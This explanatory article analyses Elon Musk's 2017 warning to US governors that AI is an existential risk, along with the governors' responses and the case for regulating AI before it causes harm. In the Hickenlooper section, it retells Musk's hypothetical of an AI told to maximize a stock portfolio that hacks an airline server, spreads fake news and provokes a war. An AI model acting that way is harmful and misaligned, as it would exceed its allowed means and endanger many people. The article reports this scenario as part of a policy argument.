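# Elon Musk's 2017 Warning to US Governors About AI as an Existential Risk

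## What was the meeting, and where did Musk and government stand on AI before it?

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, on 15 July 2017. He told the governors that artificial intelligence (AI) was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization, and that government should regulate it before it did serious harm. AI researchers, technology executives and the press argued over the warning for weeks, often using what was then specialist vocabulary.

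An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilization. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if societies later recovered. The phrase was unfamiliar enough in 2015 that The Christian Science Monitor asked what these risks were in its article *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Some definitions are stricter. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a National Science and Technology Council report, defines AGI as a system at least as advanced as a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

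The fear connecting these terms is roughly that a machine able to do AI research as well as its makers might design a better machine, which might design a better one still, until the results were beyond human understanding or control. If such machines also ran critical systems, people could lose control of their future or die out. The Council, a White House body that coordinates federal science policy, described this chain of events in its 2016 report but added that it was far from certain that such explosive growth was likely, or even possible.

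### What governors can regulate

The National Governors Association (NGA) dates from 1908 and brings together the leaders of 55 states, territories and commonwealths. It cannot pass laws. Governors use its meetings to agree positions on federal legislation, and its permanent staff then lobby Congress, as the Center for the Study of Federalism explains in *National Governors' Association* (2006). The association also publishes examples of state policies that have worked.

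Each chair serves for a year and picks a theme. The outgoing chair in 2017, Terry McAuliffe of Virginia, had chosen cybersecurity. He announced in Providence that 38 governors had signed a compact pledging to improve how their states governed cybersecurity, prepare for attacks and train more workers. A chair's initiative can directly produce little more than promises, a handbook and some momentum.

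Individual governors have more power than their association. They carry out the laws that legislatures pass and can sign or veto bills, but the textbook chapter *Governors and the Executive Branch* treats them as generally weaker than legislatures in making policy. According to an NGA summary in Exploros' *Governors Powers and Authority*, they can use executive orders to trigger emergency powers and create advisory or investigative commissions. So a governor could have set up a commission to study AI without waiting for a bill, but would have needed the legislature to impose binding rules on AI developers.

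State law governs much business activity, including consumer protection, insurance and civil liability. In July 2017, no general federal statute on AI development preempted, or overrode, state rules. But a state could not bind a laboratory in London or Beijing, and courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily.

Federal officials set safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls, while states license drivers and register cars. In September 2016, the Department of Transportation published a model state policy to clarify federal and state roles in regulating automated cars. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Musk would cite to the governors as a model, regulates aviation safety, and no governor could have created an equivalent agency for the whole country.

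### The invitation from Nevada

Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, invited Musk to Providence. Sandoval was taking over as chair of the National Governors Association and wanted to launch his theme, "Ahead of the Curve: Innovation Governors". In the association's announcement, *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear*, he promised a year of work on new technologies and how governors could stay ahead of them. Musk was to discuss emerging technologies and their effects on energy and transportation. The announcement mentions self-driving cars in passing but does not otherwise refer to artificial intelligence.

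Sandoval and Musk had already done business together. In 2014, Nevada gave Tesla a $1.3 billion incentive package to build its battery factory, the Gigafactory, in the north of the state, according to Michelle Rindels of The Nevada Independent, in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. Sandoval's government was trying to move the state's economy beyond gambling and tourism, and the factory was the showpiece of that effort. Sandoval, who had received the chair's gavel from McAuliffe by drone, introduced Musk to the other governors as the "personification of technological innovation".

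Musk's session was the last of a three-day meeting and began at 2 p.m. The National Governors Association (NGA) and the Associated Press both date it to Saturday, though Rindels says it was on Friday. More than 30 governors attended the meeting, according to the NGA's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration*, but not all of them were necessarily at Musk's session. They had already heard from Vice President Mike Pence on health care and from Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau on trade and partnership. Other sessions covered apprenticeships and flood prevention. AI came up in Musk's session when Sandoval, grinning, asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, according to the public radio station WEKU (2017).

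### What Musk had at stake

Musk was asking for regulation of AI while several of his companies wanted relief from regulation in their own industries. Axios (2017) observed that Tesla, SpaceX and the Boring Company, his new tunnelling business, all depended on new approaches to regulation, and that in the same appearance he urged governors to be careful about the rules they made and what they subsidized. Tesla also owned SolarCity, a rooftop solar company with fights over energy policy in Nevada.

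The sharpest dispute was over car sales. Tesla wanted to sell directly to customers, but many states have franchise laws that require manufacturers to sell through independent dealers. Musk did not raise this on stage, but the Associated Press reported from Providence that he did in private. Tesla had asked for a one-on-one meeting with Governor John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked it from selling cars there. Edwards said the meeting was short and that he told Musk to come to Louisiana and work out a compromise with the dealers' association. The subject also came up in Musk's private meetings with Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island, the host, and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut.

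Some of the governors listening to Musk were therefore also people he was lobbying. That doesn't make his warning about AI insincere, because a person can consistently think that car dealers have too much legal protection and that AI developers face too little scrutiny.

His interests in AI itself were less clear. Tesla was developing self-driving cars. Neuralink, which he had helped found the year before, was working on brain implants, which he presented partly as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines. He was also co-chair of OpenAI, a non-profit research laboratory whose backers had committed $1 billion, as OpenAI (2015) announced at its founding. A regulator that slowed every laboratory would have slowed OpenAI, but it might also have helped OpenAI, as a newcomer, by holding back Google, then the leader in the field. Which effect would have been larger depends on how the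 rules were designed, and he had not proposed a design.

### Musk's earlier warnings

Musk had been making the argument for almost three years. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) aerospace conference on 24 October 2014, an audience member asked him about AI, and he said it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. In the fuller quotation from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, he also compared AI developers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. He said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", but did not mention the states.

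Musk first put his money into research. After attending a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, he gave $10 million to its organizer, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. According to CSER (2015), most of the grants were to pay for technical work on making AI safe and beneficial, and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. The institute used the gift to fund 37 projects, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy added money of its own.

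Musk also wrote in 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama to encourage AI regulation, and had not promoted Tesla or SpaceX (Mollman 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*). He later told a federal jury in Oakland that the meeting was in 2015 and that he spent an hour on the dangers of AI (Kastle FM, *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI*). The exact date is unclear. Mollman mentions a dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, while the Obama Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)* lists two White House events that year, a dinner with scientific leaders in March and a visit on 21 May. The May visit seems the best fit for a private conversation, though the library warns that its list may be incomplete.

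In an October 2016 interview with *Wired*, Obama said that "all of us" had spoken to people like Musk who worried about the superintelligent machine. He saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was on the horizon, and he thought future generations would see it coming and figure it out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted these remarks in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). They confirm that Musk's concern had reached Obama, but they do not show that Musk asked for regulation.

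OpenAI followed in December 2015. Its founders wrote that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits, but could also do enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly. They proposed a leading laboratory with no shareholders to satisfy, and did not call for government rules. In the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

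In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 voluntary principles for AI that grew out of it. Musk endorsed the principles, one of which is that planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact.

Musk had previously spoken about AI to engineers, researchers and donors, and to one president in private. In Providence he made his case in public to elected officials of both parties who could sign bills and appoint commissions. The NBC News headline *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different* goes too far, since he had spent the first months of 2017 advising President Donald Trump on a business council. Fortune (2017) reported that in February he defended his seat there by pointing out that he had raised climate change at a meeting. He left when Trump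 pulled out of the Paris climate accord, about six weeks before the governors met. When an audience member in Providence asked about that decision, Musk said he had argued on the council for sustainability and a kinder immigration policy, among "other issues", but he did not name AI.

### The federal position

The federal government had already considered the danger Musk described. The National Science and Technology Council's October 2016 report, which followed five public workshops and 161 written submissions, concluded that this danger should have little effect on policy.

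The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter called machines with broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The notes show more uncertainty. One gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, and another cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years out were rarely better than coin-flips, which makes the letter's 20-year forecast hard to rely on.

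The Council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones. The Council's conclusion depends on this claim, which is plausible for research and monitoring but less plausible for a power to halt dangerous projects. A government might badly need that power if it were worried about superintelligence, but might never need it if it were worried only about faulty products.

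The report also recorded a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. They preferred to adapt existing rules, product by product. Some were scathing about the larger fears. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs.

The Council did, however, recommend that a federal subcommittee track milestones toward general AI and report regularly to senior officials. It also recommended that the government follow progress abroad and that industry keep the government informed, including about milestones likely to arrive soon. This comes close to Musk's first request in Providence, that the government know what developers are doing. But under the Council's plan companies would have supplied the information voluntarily, and the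 Council itself noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

MIRI, a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, called the report "very promising" because it took long-term research seriously at all. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the government had underestimated the technology and therefore made weak recommendations on transparency.

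In late 2016, a follow-up report on automation from Obama's White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers whom AI would disadvantage. Axios, in *Mnuchin* (2017), quoted Trump's treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, as saying on 24 March 2017 that the loss of human jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Gizmodo's transcript of the video has "my radar screen", which makes the remark more of a personal view. The same day, PwC put 38% of US jobs at high risk of automation by 2030. *Give Mnuchin a Break* (Murray, 2017) cited that figure alongside Musk's latest warning in *Vanity Fair*. Mnuchin had been asked about employment, so his answer does not establish what he or the administration thought about existential risk, although people later quoted it as evidence that Washington was ignoring the dangers of AI.

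## What did Musk tell the governors, and what did they ask him?

Sandoval interviewed Musk on stage and then let other governors ask him questions. Morris (2017) reported that afternoon, in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, that the exchange lasted about an hour and that AI took up only a small part of it. Most of the rest was about cars, batteries, solar power and rockets.

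The fullest record is The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, a transcript of the whole session. It contains some obvious errors, such as listing Nevada's incentive package for Tesla as $13 billion, ten times the actual figure, and spelling Axios as "Axius". A second transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, covers only Musk's longest answer on AI, and news reports quote several of the same lines. The versions agree on the substance, though a few differences in wording change what Musk was claiming.

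### "Regulations are immortal"

Musk's first remarks on regulation were about innovation in general, and they were more wary of regulation than his later remarks on AI. Sandoval asked what governors should consider when making policy for innovation. Musk said it was important to get the rules right, and compared lawmaking to professional sport, where a game with badly designed rules won't be good. He thought American rules were still better than those anywhere else, but warned that it was very easy to make a rule that inhibited innovation without realizing it.

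Musk said the trouble with regulations is that they are "immortal". They stay in force until someone repeals them, and they gain momentum in the meantime. A legislature may pass a rule for good reasons, but nobody removes it when those reasons no longer apply. He said that in the early days of the car, a lot of states required someone to walk a hundred paces ahead of the vehicle with a lantern on a pole, a rule they did eventually drop. He advised reviewing even well-made regulations periodically to check that they still served the greater good.

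Musk also told the governors that the tax system should favor innovation, because "whatever you incent will happen". He said it should favor small companies in particular, since a sapling needs more protection than a giant redwood. Sandoval asked how he would answer critics of the incentives that Nevada gave Tesla. Musk replied that the press had made 20 years of tax relief sound like a check from the state, and that he was still waiting for the check. He put the real value at $50 million to $60 million a year, for a factory that cost $5 billion just to start up.

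Before AI came up, the governors had heard a fairly conventional business case for light, up-to-date rules and well-aimed tax breaks. Musk returned to his point about incentives when he discussed AI companies, but he didn't return to his point about the immortality of rules or explain how a new AI agency would avoid producing rules that nobody goes back to remove. It is fair to ask this of anyone who wants to create such an agency early and in a hurry.

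### Sandoval's question about robots

After a discussion of solar panels and transmission lines, Sandoval, the host, asked Musk whether robots would take everybody's jobs and how much AI he saw coming into the workplace. The governors had been talking about the workforce that day, and Sandoval introduced the question by saying, "Somebody asked me to ask you this." This exchange began the part of the session that made headlines.

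Musk talked about a worse danger before he got to jobs. He started with his credentials. In both transcripts he says he has "exposure" to the most cutting-edge AI, while Morris quotes him as having "access" to it. Exposure is the weaker claim, since a person can see a demonstration without being able to examine the system. He didn't tell the governors what he had seen or at which laboratory, so they had to take his word for it. He said that he kept sounding the alarm, but that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people, because the danger seemed "so ethereal".

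Musk then gave his reason for acting early. He said regulation is normally reactive. Bad things happen, there is a public outcry, and after many years the government sets up an agency to regulate the industry. He added that companies that don't like regulators telling them what to do oppose it, and the whole process takes forever.

Musk thought this slow process had been bad in the past but survivable. Car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harmed some people without harming society as a whole. AI was different because it was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He didn't spell this out, but if AI destroys society, nobody may be left to protest and set up a regulatory agency. He therefore considered AI a rare case for proactive regulation, with rules in place before the harm. By the time government was reactive, he said, "it's too late".

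Musk evidently expected this to sound odd coming from him, because he immediately described his own experience of being regulated. He said regulation was "not fun" and could be "pretty irksome". The Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated his cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated his rockets. But he thought people would say "hell no" if asked whether they wanted to abolish the FAA and risk manufacturers cutting corners because profits were down that quarter, and that even extreme libertarians would want somebody keeping an eye on the aircraft companies. He was against over-regulation "for sure", but said government needed to act on AI "pronto".

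Musk used aviation for two purposes in this answer. He first cited plane crashes as harm limited enough for society to survive and learn from, and then cited the aviation regulator, the FAA, as something worth copying. The two uses are compatible if he wanted to copy the FAA's job of checking the work of companies under pressure to save money, rather than how government came to create the agency.

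Musk then turned to Sandoval's actual question. He said there would certainly be a lot of job disruption, because robots would be able to do everything better than people, and he meant all people. He wasn't sure exactly what to do about this. The crowd laughed at that point, according to e-Discovery Team's transcript. He went on to call it "the scariest problem to me", but it isn't clear what he was referring to. The sentences just before are about machines outperforming people at work, while the sentence just after calls for government regulation. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, a report by National Public Radio (NPR), applied the phrase to AI as a whole. That is a reasonable reading, but he may have meant a world in which nobody has anything useful to do.

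Musk's second argument for regulation was that competition forced companies to race to build AI. If your competitor is building it and you aren't, he said, "they will crush you". A company with doubts about safety could not act on them alone, since its shareholders would ask why it wasn't developing AI faster when its competitor was. The earlier remark about incentives applies here too. Executives who would all prefer to go more slowly may still all go fast, because stopping alone would badly hurt any one of them.

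Musk said regulators should tell every company to pause and make sure that the technology was safe. Once the regulators were convinced, the companies could proceed, and "otherwise, slow down". He argued that regulators had to do this "for all the teams in the game", because a pause that bound only one company would give another the lead.

This was the strongest power Musk described that afternoon. A developer would need a regulator's agreement before going ahead, and the regulator would not have to show that anything had gone wrong. Musk didn't say what evidence should convince the regulator, or whether the pause should apply to research, training new systems or selling them. He closed by returning to jobs, saying that transport accounted for something like 12% of them and would be among the first things to become fully autonomous, and that robots would eventually do everything, "bar nothing".

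"Let's move back," Sandoval said, and asked how many of Tesla's new Model 3 cars would be coming out that year.

### The questions that were not about AI

Seven governors then asked questions, the first five about subjects other than AI. Phil Scott of Vermont asked whether cars could carry their own solar panels. Musk said they could, but that a car has too little surface area and spends too much time indoors. Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota asked whether cheap gasoline would hurt electric cars, Matt Bevin of Kentucky asked whether Musk felt the pressure of Tesla's $54 billion valuation, and Asa Hutchinson of Arkansas asked what was wrong with NASA.

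Doug Burgum of North Dakota came closest to the subject when he asked about cybersecurity in cars that were "a rolling piece of software". Musk said that one of the biggest risks with self-driving vehicles was a hack of a whole fleet at once. He said somebody could send every autonomous Tesla in the country to Rhode Island as a prank, and that would be the end of Tesla. He proposed that each car should have a button that no software could override, which would return control to the people inside and cut the link to the company's servers. Tesla also encrypted the main systems within a car separately, so that an intruder who got into one would not automatically get into the rest.

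A governor could have written that idea into a bill, but Musk proposed nothing as specific for AI in general. This isn't surprising, since he knew far more about how a Tesla works than about a machine that did not yet exist. It helps explain why the two governors who came back to AI both wanted to know what he was asking for in practice.

In answering Daugaard, Musk also gave a second case in which he wanted government to step in. He said the price of gasoline left out the probable harm from changing the chemistry of the atmosphere and the oceans, so it did not encourage the right behavior. He compared this to garbage, saying that if dumping it were free, the trees would be full of it. He added that governments had done a lot of good by regulating other emissions such as sulfur. His support for AI regulation was less of an exception to his general views than the talk of immortal regulations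 had suggested, because in both cases he thought private companies, left alone, would give too little weight to harm to others.

### Hickenlooper asks what leaders should do

John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was the sixth to speak. He joked that investors must call Musk whenever Musk said publicly that Tesla's stock price was too high. Then he went back to something he had written down and asked whether Musk had called AI the fundamental, existential risk facing civilization.

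Musk replied that in his opinion AI was "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization". This went further than his earlier answer because it ranked AI above other possible existential risks, such as nuclear war. Morris quotes him as saying "greatest" rather than "biggest", and uses that version in his headline.

Hickenlooper then asked what Musk would advise a group of leaders to do about something that was "such a large landscape" and yet obviously so important. Musk replied that government exists to ensure the public good and to see that somebody deals with dangers to the public, "hence, the regulatory thing". He said the first order of business was to learn as much as possible, understand the issues and look closely at AI developers' progress.

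His main example of that progress was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, built by Google's London AI laboratory, DeepMind. Musk said people had thought a computer would never beat the best human player, or was 20 years away from doing so, but AlphaGo had "absolutely crushed" the world's best player the year before. He said it could now play the top 50 at once and crush them all. He added that robots could learn to walk from nothing within hours, faster than any biological being. Rindels reported the game example as video games, but the transcript has Go. Musk used AlphaGo to show the governors that people had badly misjudged the speed of the field, and might do so again with something that mattered more than a board game.

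Musk then turned to what AI might do. He said the most dangerous thing was also the hardest to grasp, because it wasn't physical. He called it "a deep intelligence in the network", apparently meaning a very capable AI with no body that acted through the internet. He said that "the pen is mightier than the sword" and that such an AI could start a war with fake news, fake press releases and spoofed email accounts (used to send messages that seem to come from somebody else).

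He illustrated this with a story, after insisting that it was purely hypothetical and that he did not think it had happened. Seemingly aware of how it might sound, he remarked during the disclaimer that he was digging his own grave. In 2014 a missile had brought down a Malaysia Airlines passenger jet near the border between Ukraine and Russia, which greatly increased tension between Russia and the European Union. Musk asked the governors to imagine an AI told to maximize the value of a stock portfolio. It could buy shares in defense companies, bet against companies that sell consumer goods, and start a war. To do so, it could hack into the airline's routing server, send a plane over a war zone, and then give an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft was flying overhead.

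The AI in this story provokes a war to achieve an ordinary commercial goal, not because it hates people or wants to rule them. Its owner set the goal and never thought to forbid war as a means to it. The AI also has no weapons, so the violence depends on soldiers who fire the missile because they believe the tip, and on politicians who escalate the conflict. Both features make the story more worrying than killer robots in the street, and perhaps more useful to a regulator, because they suggest things to check, such as what goal a developer has set and what other computers the system can reach.

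Musk did not draw these lessons himself, and some coverage left out part of his story. Morris explained that the war would pump up defense investments, but the Associated Press reported only that a deep intelligence could start wars by manipulating information, omitting the portfolio that gave it a reason to. The story also falls short of the existential risk Musk had claimed a few minutes earlier. A war between Russia and Europe might be a catastrophe without ending civilization, and he did not describe the further steps that would make it existential.

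Hickenlooper got no chance to raise this. Time was running short, and Sandoval called on the governor of Arizona.

### Ducey objects

Doug Ducey, a Republican, was the only governor to challenge Musk on AI from the floor. He said he had spent much of his time in office trying to reduce and eliminate regulations, and was surprised that Musk suggested introducing them "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, another NPR report, gives Ducey's remarks in almost the same words as the transcript.

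He then gave the analogy of a newly invented gas that was colorless, odorless, tasteless and explosive. People would say that you had to ban it, "and then we'd have no natural gas". In other words, an accurate list of a new technology's dangers can be a poor basis for policy, because it leaves out the benefits and the ways people learn to handle the dangers. Ducey said Musk had given some examples of how AI could be an existential threat, but he still didn't understand what type of regulations policymakers should adopt "beyond slow down". Policymakers, he added, didn't typically get in front of entrepreneurs and innovators. Rindels summarized this as a question about how governors should respond to rogue robots, which makes it sound much friendlier than it was.

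In his reply, Musk came closer to making a proposal than anywhere else in the session. "Right now the government does not even have insight," he said. He said the government should set up a standard regulatory agency that would first work to understand the state of AI activity and then put regulations in place to ensure public safety.

This met much of Ducey's objection. He had opposed making rules before understanding the technology, and Musk's proposed agency would learn about AI before regulating it. They still disagreed about whether to create the agency now, but that was a much smaller dispute than Ducey thought they were having. When Ducey asked what type of regulations Musk had in mind, Musk said only that they should protect the public. He did not respond to the natural gas analogy.

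This agency is also hard to reconcile with the one in his answer to Sandoval. It would begin by finding out what was happening, whereas the regulators he described to Sandoval would tell every company to pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to go on. Presumably Musk meant that the agency would first gain insight and then oversight, the power to set and enforce rules, including a pause. But the race he had described would then continue while the agency was learning. He gave no timetable for that, although he complained that ordinary regulation took many years.

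Musk also left out details that anyone drafting a bill would have needed. He didn't say whether companies would have to hand over information, which companies the agency would cover, or what it should look for. Nor did he say whether it should be a state or federal body, though the American regulators he named were all federal. He was speaking to governors, but he didn't mention anything a state could do about AI. The Drive's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Discusses the Need for Autonomy Regulation* describes a committee that would assign the work to an agency, but no committee appears in the transcript.

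Musk spent more of his reply on an objection that Ducey hadn't raised. He expected AI companies, "most of them, not mine", to squawk that regulation would stifle innovation and drive the industry to China. He said it wouldn't, pointing out that Boeing hadn't moved to China and still built aircraft in the United States, and that the same was true of carmakers. He called the idea that companies would leave for countries with looser rules "false on the face of it" unless the rules were really overbearing, and said he was not talking about rules like that. The comparison may not hold for AI, because a software laboratory may be easier to move than an aircraft factory.

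He finished by predicting that once there was awareness in government, "people will be extremely afraid, as they should be". The Associated Press and KQED both have this wording, but Rindels quotes him as saying "you will be extremely scared", which would have aimed the remark at the governors themselves. In either version, he had already decided what the agency would find. An agency that sincerely studied the danger might conclude that it was smaller or further away than people feared, which would weaken the case for the second stage. Musk did not allow for that result, so a governor who shared Ducey's doubts could reasonably have suspected that "insight" was just the first step in imposing rules.

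Ducey had no follow-up, and Ina Fried of Axios used the only audience question to ask about Trump's business council.

### How the governors took it

"You could have heard a pin drop," Hickenlooper told NPR on the Tuesday evening after the meeting. He said that the room was silent the couple of times Musk paused, that everyone was "spellbound", and that no one knew what to say. He felt as if he were in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison, and believed many of the others felt the same. He had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard that weekend, and was already considering how governors might work on the issue together.

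Hickenlooper's memory of what Musk said was less accurate. In the NPR interview, he described a highly developed AI that could shut down whole parts of cities by turning off the electricity or cutting off the water. Musk said none of this in the recorded session. Hickenlooper may have been working out the consequences for himself, since governors have to deal with power and water outages.

Musk had said that companies resist regulators and that this causes delay. Hickenlooper also argued for acting early, because once an industry has grown up, everyone in it has a self-interest, and regulating it "means taking away something from somebody who's already got it". This political reason for regulating early also applies to technologies that pose no existential risk.

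The transcripts only partly support his account of a spellbound room. The crowd laughed at least once during the long answer on AI. After Musk claimed that civilization was at risk, Sandoval asked about car production, and the next five governors also asked about subjects other than AI. Perhaps they weren't much impressed, or didn't know what to say. Morris described Musk as "unusually subdued" that day, so some of the silence may have come from people trying to hear him.

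KQED reported that some politicians at the conference doubted whether it was wise to regulate a technology still in development, though Ducey was the only one to say so during the session. Others thought Musk had given them too little to work with. When NPR's David Greene introduced the story in a conversation with the technology reporter Aarti Shahani, he played Hickenlooper's remarks about the silence and the great inventors, then said Musk's message "was also remarkably vague". He also said Musk had called AI "out of control", but Musk had used those words on stage to describe investors' expectations of Tesla.

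The National Governors Association, in its own summary of the closing session, noted the question-and-answer with Musk but did not mention AI.

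## Is his case for regulating AI before harm occurs sound?

Musk scattered his reasons among remarks to the governors about jobs and car companies. His argument has four premises. He never stated the last one, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

1. Governments usually regulate a dangerous technology only after it has hurt people and the public has protested, which takes many years.
2. AI could end civilization, and nobody can pass a law after that.
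3. Companies can't slow down on their own, because their competitors would overtake them.
4. Government can make rules now that would reduce the danger at a cost worth paying.

Therefore, government should regulate AI before it does serious harm.

Many AI researchers doubted that AI posed an existential risk, but Musk's argument can hold even if the chance of disaster is low, as long as it is high enough to justify the burden of the rules. If so, he had a good case for watching AI companies early and for giving somebody the power to stop them. His case for making every company pause in 2017 was much weaker, because nobody could have said then what a company would have to prove before it started again.

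### Does regulation usually come late?

American food and drug law fits Musk's account well. A national bill failed in 1880, and members of Congress introduced more than 100 others over the next 25 years, according to the Food and Drug Administration's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. Congress finally acted in 1906, after revelations about filthy meat-packing plants, poisonous preservatives and worthless patent medicines.

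That law did not make companies test their drugs. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people, many of them children. Its maker had broken the law only by calling it an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains. A reform bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933 passed in 1938, and it required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

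The next big reform followed the same course. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug regulation in 1960, but his bill was making no progress until the effects of thalidomide became known, according to the trade magazine PharmTech. The sleeping pill had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. In 1962 Congress tightened the safety rules and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

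Thalidomide did much less damage in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the market. She could do this because the 1938 law required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a drug. So a law that Congress passed in reaction to one poison worked as proactive regulation against another. This is encouraging for drugs but less helpful for Musk's problem, because Congress passed that law only after 107 deaths, and the next one only after thousands of children were injured in other countries. Americans could not learn in the same way from a disaster that ended civilization, even if it began abroad.

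Congress sometimes acts on an investigation alone, though slowly. A committee began studying chemicals in food in 1950, but Congress took until 1958 to pass a law requiring makers of food additives to show that their products were safe. The FDA chronology lists no mass poisoning between those dates.

Cars fit Musk's argument better. Congress provided for federal safety standards in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry. By then Americans had been buying cars for about 70 years, and more than a million people had died on the roads.

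Aviation, the industry whose regulator Musk praised, fits his account worst. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the urging of aviation industry leaders, who thought the airplane would never reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that favored its own regulation. The archivist Charles Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers that an exaggeration but agrees that the airlines badly needed help, because the public didn't trust them and they had no liability insurance.

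This contradicts Musk's claim that companies resist regulators, but not his claim that regulation follows harm, since pilots had been dying in crashes for years. It also suggests that companies might welcome a regulator when fear is keeping customers away. AI companies showed little sign of that problem in 2017.

The 1958 law that created the FAA was partly reactive and partly proactive. *America 250* (Ronan, 2026) recounts that two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. But the FAA history also attributes the law to the approaching introduction of jet airliners, so Congress was also thinking about a future danger.

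Atomic energy is the best example of early control. In 1946 Congress created a civilian commission to own and control nuclear material, more than a decade before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. But atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the year before, so legislators had already seen the danger. The government had also built the technology and had no powerful private industry to overrule. In 2017 private companies led the development of AI, and the danger Musk described was still hypothetical.

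Musk was right that governments usually regulate after harm occurs. They have occasionally acted earlier, but mostly when the danger was already obvious or the industry wanted rules, and neither was true of AI.

### Why learning from accidents can fail

Regulating after harm occurs is often tolerable. Suppose an aircraft has ten hidden faults. Every fault has a 5% chance each year of causing a crash that kills 100 people, after which investigators find the fault and fix it. Over ten years, about four of the faults will cause crashes and about 400 people will die. That is terrible, but only about six faults will remain, and the aircraft will keep getting safer.

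Suppose an AI system has ten faults, each with an independent 5% chance per year of ending civilization. Nobody could fix a fault after it caused harm. The chance of surviving ten years would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

If inspectors found nine of the ten faults before anyone switched the system on, the chance of survival would rise to about 60%. Early inspection would therefore be very valuable, but not nearly good enough. An AI regulator would have to be much more thorough than an aviation regulator, which can miss a fault and get another chance. Musk didn't mention this difference when he cited the FAA as a model.

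The numbers are invented, but the assumption that the first failure is the final one matters more. AI might fail in smaller ways first, and governments could learn from those failures. Even the killer robots in the street that Musk described would serve as a warning, because nearly everyone would survive and could respond.

Waiting, then, would be fatal only if the worst failure came without smaller ones before it, or too soon after them for government to respond. The second seems more plausible. The drug reform that began in 1933 took five years and a mass poisoning to become law, and AI could change a great deal in five years. This is a good argument for having an agency ready before the first serious accident, but it does not establish that the agency should already be restricting companies.

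### Would companies race if they preferred caution?

Musk's claim that competition forces companies to race may sound like an excuse, but a simple example shows how it could be true.

Two companies, A and B, are competing for a market worth 100. If both are careful, they split it and nothing goes wrong. If only one races, it takes 90 and leaves 10, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race, they split the market again, but the chance of disaster rises to 40%. Their average payoffs, with A's first, are:

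| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 8 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 72 rather than 50 if B is careful, and 30 rather than 8 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 30, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a regulator fines each company 30 for racing, racing against a careful competitor brings in 42, less than the 50 from being careful. Racing against another racer brings in nothing, less than the 8 from being careful. So both companies are careful, each gets 50, and neither pays the fine. But if the rule covers only A, B still races and A gets 8. This is why Musk wanted the pause to cover every company.

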